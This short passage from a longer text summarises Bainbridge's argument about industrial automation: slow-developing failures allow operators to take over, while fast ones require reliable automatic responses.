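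Bainbridge made the same distinction for industrial plants. An operator with several minutes to work out what is happening can reasonably take over, but a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that nobody should build a process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable and no reliable automatic response exists.
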